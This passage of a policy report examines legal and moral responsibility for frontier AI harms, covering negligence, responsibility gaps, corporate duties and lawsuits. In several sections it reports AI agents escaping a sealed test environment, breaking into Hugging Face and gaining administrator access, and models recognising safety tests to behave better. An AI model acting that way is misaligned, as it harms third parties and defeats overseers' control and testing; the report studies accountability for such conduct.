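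The public learned of the disagreement almost four months after the July models, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models. The kind of regular access Amodei has proposed for embedded evaluators could shorten that delay.

### What counts as reasonable care

Disagreement among experts affects who has to pay when an AI system causes harm. Under negligence law, people who cause harm are generally liable if they failed to take reasonable care. A developer whose model causes harm might argue that it took the same precautions as every other developer, and that experts had not agreed that more were needed.

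An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and one captain testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a reliable set cost little and an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they decide for themselves what reasonable care requires.

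On this reasoning, a developer could not excuse a weak safeguard just by showing that its rivals' were weaker. A court would also not have to accept the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic do less when competitors do less. American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors, letting the profession's customs define proper treatment. Frontier developers have a weaker claim to such deference because their practices are only a few years old and they admit that competition affects them.

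The comparison is limited because the radio was "available". A company cannot be negligent for failing to use a test that does not exist, such as one that no model could ever recognise as a test. But a court could still ask whether a careful company would have released the model without such a test.

Hand later suggested weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In the release example at the start of this report, waiting a month costs the developer $500 million and a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage. By this measure, launching without the extra tests is negligent if it adds more than a 0.5% chance of disaster. The example assumed 1%, so the developer should have waited. An expert who put the chance eight times lower, at about 0.13%, would not find the developer negligent. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by about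 the same factor in their estimates of the chance of extinction.

The judge also decides which experts the jury may hear. Until 1993, federal courts asked mainly whether specialists generally accepted a witness's methods. Since then, as Goldman describes, judges have weighed general acceptance alongside other criteria, such as peer review. An engineer who can reproduce the fault that let criminals into a hospital's network should meet these criteria easily. A witness who estimates the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe would have much more trouble meeting them, so courts will probably judge ordinary AI accidents better than the risks that worry researchers most.

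A lawsuit could also uncover evidence that an outside review had to leave out, since a court can order a company to hand over confidential documents and limit who may read them. A developer that had received a specific warning from an evaluator would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against inviting evaluators in, unless the law requires it.

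## What programmers and researchers are responsible for

When a court finds that a developer took too little care, it usually makes the company pay. The people who trained, tested and approved the model may pay nothing, whether or not they deserve blame. Blame usually depends on how much people controlled and knew, and machine learning reduces both.

### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias used a candle to show how people normally divide responsibility for machines and tools. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. Matthias argued that this division fails for machines that learn.

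One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The building's staff gave no wrong command. The programmer chose a sound learning method and could not have predicted what the system would do. In a conventional program, the programmer could have read the code and found the mistake. But a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where he thinks nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

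Frontier models fit this argument in most ways. Their developers do not write their behaviour line by line, and tests are an unreliable guide to that behaviour when a model can detect that it is being tested. But the lift keeps learning after installation, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before release, so they can at least test the same model that customers will use.

A manufacturer may also deserve blame for selling a machine whose behavior it cannot predict. Matthias raises this only in a footnote, as a separate question, but it may be the main question for frontier AI. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted exactly how its agents would break into Hugging Face in 2026. But anyone who runs agents that look for ways into computer systems can foresee that they might escape a badly sealed test environment.

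### Many hands

Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and those who know about a danger may not have the power to stop it, as in the release example. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that people give up on individual blame too easily. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and he interprets both excuses narrowly. An executive who should have known that a drilling crew was likely to make a certain kind of mistake, for example because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly, cannot plead ignorance just because he did not foresee the exact mistake. Thompson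 also doubts most claims of compulsion, since officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options.

He also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one person, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible for the act. This matters for AI because people at one developer often point out that its rivals would continue if it stopped.

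A better argument is that a replacement would do the job less carefully. This may well be true, but a researcher who argues it should be able to name something they made safer. People who test models for dangerous behaviour can often do that, but it is harder for those whose job is to make models more capable.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, apply all four to machine learning:

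- **Many hands.** The people involved now include outsiders, because developers build on software and models from other organisations.
- **"Bugs".** Programmers present errors as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this more believable, since even good models make some mistakes. If a skin cancer detector is 94% accurate, its developer can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%.
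- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine for a decision that someone chose to give it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own their software and profit from it, while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

Bugs can become harder to excuse over time. Once programmers have a good tool for catching a certain kind of error, leaving that error in starts to look careless, as sailing without a radio did in the tugboat case.

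### Whether there is a gap at all

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Most people would not blame the driver, but they would be appalled if he called it bad luck and refused to speak to the parents. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this duty to explain strict moral answerability, and it does not depend on fault.

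Kiener then imagines a crash involving a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when someone else is responsible too.

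This gives victims a right to hear from the people involved, but not much more. The lorry driver can meet his obligation by explaining that he did his best and expressing regret. A family that wants compensation, or wants someone fired, still has to show fault or rely on the law. And if a hundred engineers all owe an explanation, each may wait for another to give it. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice.

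The public does not seem to see a gap either. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers responsible when the AI itself had played the main part in the harm. They judged a developer that had skipped safety evaluations about as harshly as one that had ignored the results for profit.

Thompson would close the gap by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. An organisation would name people to watch for flaws in how it works and to fix them or recommend changes. If a disaster followed from a flaw they had neglected, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many others had contributed. These overseers should be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have usually worked and had friends there for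 years.

An AI developer could, for example, name one person who must certify before each release that the model did not recognise its safety tests. That person would have to check only this, rather than predict everything the model might do, and refuse to sign if the evidence was poor. They would need the time to check and the power to refuse, because otherwise the role would only provide someone convenient to blame.

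### The Volkswagen engineer

Around 2006, engineers at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met new US pollution limits. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, James Liang's job was to calibrate the software to recognise the American tests. An independent study later found that the cars' emissions on the road were more than 30 times higher than in the laboratory. Liang helped mislead regulators even after they began asking questions.

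Liang pleaded guilty, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal* reports that prosecutors accepted that he was not the mastermind. They still wanted him in prison, so that other employees would not excuse crimes as "following orders". The judge imposed a longer sentence than they had asked for, and a fine ten times as large. According to The Truth About Cars' *Former Volkswagen Diesel Engineer Headed to the Big House* (2017), Liang earned about $250,000 a year, and the judge told him that the right thing would have been to walk away.

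Liang knew what the software did and could have refused to work on it, so he met both conditions for blame, however many colleagues took part. Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, but usually nobody programmed them to do so. A researcher whose model learned this behaviour in training is in a very different position from Liang, though one who knew about it and reported the good test score without mentioning it would be much closer to his position.

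Courts also punished some of the people above Liang, though much later. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that a German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, while the highest-ranking of the four received only a suspended sentence. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denied responsibility, and the court had suspended his case because of his health. During the trial the four managers accused one another and Winterkorn, and heise's *Emissions fraud* reports that they saw themselves as scapegoats.

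### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Federal investigators found that she had been watching television on her phone, according to Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*. She had denied using the phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

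The same investigators also criticised Uber. Its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut each test car's crew from two people to one and done little to check that the remaining person paid attention. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company.

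The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over how the system behaved.

The description only partly fits Vasquez. She could have braked if she had been watching, so she had some control and deserved some blame. But people are bad at supervising a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and Uber chose to rely on one person to do this for hours at a time. Under Thompson's approach, whoever removed the second crew member would also be responsible if they should have foreseen that a lone driver's attention would lapse.

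### Licences and the right to refuse

Bridge engineers and doctors answer to a licensing board as well as to an employer. In the United States, a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the plans for many kinds of structure. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A steel company had proposed a change that doubled the load on a crucial joint, and the engineering firm had approved it without recalculating. Many people had handled the drawings, but the engineer who sealed them had to answer for the design. Missouri revoked his licence and his project engineer's, although neither man faced criminal charges.

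A licence also makes it easier for a professional to refuse a task. A hospital can dismiss a surgeon who will not perform a dangerous operation, but any surgeon it hires instead could lose a licence for performing it. This weakens the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. AI researchers need no licence, so a company that loses a cautious one can hire someone bolder who does not face that risk.

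Software engineers have codes of ethics but face few sanctions for breaking them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, tells its members to report risks and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but nobody needs to be a member to write software.

The association opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. US licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. Few people had a reason to take it, because employers did not ask for the licence and most states do not require one for engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. Candidates also typically needed several years of experience under a licensed engineer, and hardly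 any licensed engineers worked in software.

Licensing AI researchers would be harder still, because a licensing board needs agreed standards and nobody has agreed on how safe a frontier model should be. A board could punish clear misconduct, such as hiding a test result or signing a false safety report, but it could not tell an honest researcher whether a 1% chance of disaster is too high. It would also have no power over researchers in other countries, so a company with foreign rivals would face the same pressure to hurry.

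### What staff can do now

Without a licence, AI staff can refuse a task, report a danger, resign or go public.

Refusing works best in large groups. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir. OpenAI's staff had even more power in 2023, when they brought back their chief executive by threatening to leave.

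A California law called SB 53 has given some protection to staff who report dangers since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously and to tell them each month what the company has done about the report.

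SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works on making models more capable may be the first to notice a danger and still not be protected. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a journalist.

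Companies can also make it expensive for employees to speak out after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year over safety concerns, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public knowledge and let him and others keep their shares.

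### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon quit his job in September 2026, as the judge had told Liang he should have done. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation announcement, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also left the industry.

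Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He was willing to consider a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

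Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Their jobs may justify different choices. Hubinger works on making models safe, so he can argue that his leaving would increase the danger. That argument holds only if his work reduces the risk more than his reputation increases it by helping the company hire and reassure the public. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing directly to what he feared. But Anthropic could replace him, and his resignation probably delayed its next model very little.

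A company can easily replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace several hundred at once. Coxon seems to have understood this. SDP Noticias' *Jacob Coxon renuncia a Anthropic y deja la industria* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to use the moment to ask for different conditions, rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Signing the *Pacing the Frontier* letter did not commit any employee to refuse work.

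### When AI writes the code

Matthias wrote in 2004 that programs that write other programs would add another layer between programmers and what they make. AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. The company reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI made the other 12% or so without that help, though a person may still have reviewed them.

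A high rate of human involvement does not mean that people have much control. Suppose an engineer spends five hours a day reviewing code. With ten changes to check, she has half an hour for each. If AI agents increase the number to a hundred, she has three minutes for each, which may be enough to spot a typing error but not a subtle flaw in how the company monitors its models. Her name is still on every approval, so if one of those changes later causes harm, she will be in much the same position as Vasquez, who was also the nearest human to a system she could not realistically supervise.

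More of the responsibility then belongs to the people who decide how the agents work. They choose which systems the agents may change, which changes need a person's approval and how many approvals one reviewer must give in a day. They may not know what a particular line of code does, but they can know that three minutes is too short to check it. Under Thompson's approach, the company would name these decision-makers in advance and let reviewers refuse to approve anything they had not had time to understand. The company would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agents, so a developer in a close race has a strong reason not to do this.

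## What boards, shareholders and companies are answerable for

Executives decide how many changes one engineer must check in a day, and they answer to a board of directors. Directors answer to shareholders, but courts rarely hold them liable for a decision that turned out badly. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties.

### What a court asks of directors

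Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors acted properly if they had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, and do not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors would take too few risks if they had to pay for every decision that failed. Most large companies also have a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot excuse bad faith, so shareholders who seek damages from a director usually have to prove bad faith.

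Shareholders can sue directors for breaching their duty of oversight, which a Delaware judge set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. They must show either that the board had no system for learning about a serious risk, or that it had one and ignored the warnings. Doing the job badly is not enough, and according to the law firm Goodwin (2019), directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or have ignored red flags. A judge quoted by Mondaq (2021) called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff.

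In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell got past the first stage of a lawsuit after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The shareholder had used a legal right to inspect company records and found no board-level system for monitoring food safety, according to *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Managers gave the board general updates and decided for themselves whether to mention safety, according to JD Supra. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business. It wrote that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable monitoring system (quoted in Jones Day, 2019).

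Two years later a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the shareholders had made a plausible case on both grounds, alleging that the board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and had responded inadequately to red flags, including press reports about the crashes.

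### Suing the board of an AI company

In the release example at the start of this report, the directors did not know that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Shareholders who sued them would have to show that this ignorance was a breach of duty.

Shareholders could easily show that safety is central to an AI company's business, since both OpenAI and Anthropic say so publicly. But the judge in the Boeing case also relied on outside regulators' supervision of aircraft safety, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders brought a similar suit over SolarWinds after Russian hackers used its software to reach its customers. The board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years. A Delaware court still dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown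 that the company broke any law on cybersecurity. Shareholders would have faced the same problem with most AI safety failures until 2026, when California's SB 53 gave frontier developers specific legal duties.

Bad faith would be harder to prove. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar one, and the White House Accord calls for one at every company that signed it. Directors who hold meetings and read reports have tried to oversee safety, even if the reports are wrong. Shareholders would need evidence that a specific warning reached the board and that the directors did nothing. Delaware made such evidence harder to get in 2025, when it generally limited shareholders' inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders might never learn of a warning that an engineer posted in an internal chat.

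OpenAI's directors are more exposed to legal liability now than they were before the Hugging Face break-in, because they know about the break-in, whether or not they heard about the earlier warning signs. If something similar happened again, a court could compare them to Boeing's directors after the first crash.

### Whose losses these suits repair

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf to recover its losses. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which was paid to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to make separate claims. The D&O Diary (2021) reported that insurance would fund the whole payment. By 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered about 1% of that. Boeing also agreed to new safety and oversight measures, which probably mattered more to future passengers.

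In the release example, a director who voted for the early launch served the company's interests, since launching was profitable for it on average. If the attacks then happened, shareholders could sue over the developer's $10 billion loss but not over others' $90 billion loss. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls suits by shareholders of benefit corporations a "hollow remedy" because most harm from AI falls on people other than shareholders. His objection applies at least as well to *Caremark* suits.

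Delaware directors, however, may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when breaking it is profitable. If a statute required the extra month of testing, directors who deliberately skipped it would breach their duty. Directors' duties therefore protect the public mainly where a legislature has already written a safety rule.

### Limited liability and companies that cannot pay

Shareholders risk only what they paid for their shares. Someone who invests $10,000 in a developer can lose at most $10,000, whether its model does a billion dollars' worth of damage or a trillion. This limited liability lets millions of strangers fund a company without worrying about its debts, and frontier developers could hardly raise the sums they need without it. But if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

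In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company tends to take too little care if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. He called such a company "judgment proof".

Suppose courts made the developer in the release example pay for all $100 billion of damage from the attacks, instead of a tenth of it. Suppose also that some danger remains after the month of testing, so the chance of the attacks is 1% if the developer waits and 2% if it launches now. Launching now is still worth $500 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it launched without the tests.

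| What the developer can pay | Expected cost of launching now instead of waiting, under strict liability | The same cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million, so it launches | $400 million, so it launches |
| $40 billion | $400 million, so it launches | $800 million, so it waits |
| $100 billion or more | $1 billion, so it waits | $2 billion, so it waits |

A developer with $20 billion can lose only $20 billion. Under strict liability, waiting a month to test lowers its chance of losing that money from 2% to 1%, which is worth $200 million. Under negligence, a developer that waits owes nothing even if the attacks happen, so waiting removes the whole 2% chance and is worth $400 million. Some companies would therefore wait under negligence but not under strict liability. Unlike strict liability, however, negligence requires a court to decide whether a month of testing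 was reasonable care, and experts may disagree about that.

The richest developers are worth enough to pay for a $100 billion disaster. But Anthropic's cash is small compared with its market value, so it might have to raise the money by selling new shares just after their price had fallen.

Evidence from pollution suggests that companies respond to limits on their liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9% at subsidiaries whose parent companies had gained protection, apparently because the subsidiaries spent less on controlling pollution. A large technology company could similarly put its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets.

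In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders cover a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. If Anthropic caused $15 trillion of damage and could pay only the $1.5 trillion it is worth, someone who had owned $1,500 of its shares would owe another $13,500. Investors would care more about safety, but courts would have to collect from millions of people in many countries, and cautious investors might sell their shares to people with no other assets to collect.

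### Investors who are outvoted

Shareholders can also vote, but at several AI companies they cannot outvote the founders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of the shares and controls about three-fifths of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report on the risks of misinformation made with generative AI. The proposal won about 17% of the vote, though by its supporters' count it won more than half of the votes that Meta's insiders did not control. A similar proposal at Alphabet, where the two founders hold a majority of the votes, won about 18%. Anthropic's founders could also defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

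These votes don't show that shareholders wanted slower development. Arjuna asked only for a report, and an investor can want information about a risk just to price the shares. Outside investors with real power might have pushed for faster growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that corporate boards in general mostly pursue value for shareholders. Founder control removes one group that could demand an explanation from the chief executive, but it doesn't make the company more or less careful.

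### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

If a government sues a company on behalf of people outside it, those people do not need the help of its shareholders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face.

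California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. It names no executive or engineer, though it leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants. Bonta makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
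- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm to everyone who depends on connected computers outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta also alleges the break-in was one of many incidents. OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Other incidents in the complaint involve Australian government websites and OpenAI's own internal systems, where agents gained administrator access. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted letters.

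OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had made an extensive effort to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. Since the break-in, it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

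The two sides disagree most about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable, citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for OpenAI to say that nobody could have imagined such an attack. They do not prove that its safeguards were unreasonable, because a company can foresee a danger and still misjudge how strong its safeguards need to be. The state probably has better evidence in the signs that staff saw in the weeks before the break-in.

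The fact that other labs have the same problem is a weak legal defence, since a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat owners were, but it is a stronger objection to singling out one company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the break-in as a "warning shot" for the world. OpenAI also published a good deal about it. If being candid mainly gives prosecutors evidence, other developers will learn to write less down. Bonta would answer that OpenAI has not been candid enough.

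The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe $302 million over its marketing of pelvic implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

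An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance before anyone is hurt, which is useful when most of the harm may come all at once. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, and those companies later settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

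Other states are also demanding answers from OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states.

### Deaths linked to ChatGPT

Bereaved families have a harder task than California because they must prove that ChatGPT helped cause a particular death. Early in 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request were wrongful death claims, two of them over the deaths of boys aged 16 and 17. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling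 Up at OpenAI* (2026), lawyers filed four more suits on October 14 and expect them to join the group.

More cases are under way in federal courts. One concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April a judge refused to drop it in favour of a related state case (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Others were brought after mass shootings. In November, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict.

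An AI company's liability for harm depends largely on whether its chatbot is a product, because makers of defective products can owe damages even if they weren't careless. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", which could defeat the claim if the court agrees, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A Florida judge let similar claims about a chatbot's design go ahead against Character Technologies. That case settled before anyone decided whether the design was defective, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

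The other main dispute is about cause. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* reports that a suit over a fatal overdose cites a California law that stops AI companies from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Matthias's responsibility gap may still exist in ethics, but a Californian developer cannot use it to avoid paying damages. Families must still show that the chatbot's behaviour affected the outcome.

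Nine states have also sued OpenAI, mostly for allegedly telling parents and other users that its products were safe when it knew of dangers. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida was the first to sue, in June, and that it also sued Sam Altman personally.

### New rules on proof and penalties

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Some failures become much easier to prove because the state can show that a developer broke its own published promise, rather than having to persuade a court that a precaution was reasonable. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

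The penalty is small for companies of this size. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes at its recent rate of $10 billion a quarter. SB 53 also gives injured people no new right to compensation, and its duty to report incidents is limited. Most of the incidents it lists involve death or injury, and nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would probably depend on whether the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

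The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. That settles the question in Europe, while American courts still disagree about it. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

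The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. These rules could decide the case for a family suing a developer that holds all the logs.

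Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can, and OpenAI had not yet put all the models involved on the market. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. A developer might argue this about a model that had recognised every available test as a test.

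### Whether insurance could restore the incentive

Neither SB 53 nor the directive solves Shavell's problem, since a company without enough money cannot pay under any rule. Governments could require developers to buy insurance, as most do for drivers.

In the example above, an insurer that covered the full $100 billion would expect to pay $2 billion if the developer launched now and $1 billion if it waited. If the premium reflected this, launching early would cost the developer an extra $1 billion for a gain of $500 million, so even a company with $20 billion would wait. This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer ran the tests. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and the insured developer has even less reason to wait than an uninsured one. An insurer would therefore need much the same access as the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company.

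It would also need $100 billion, far more than insurers normally offer to one customer. US nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each reactor's operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to watch how the others behave, and a similar pool would give careful AI developers a reason to watch careless ones. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability at roughly the size of the pool, so the public would still bear any losses above that amount.

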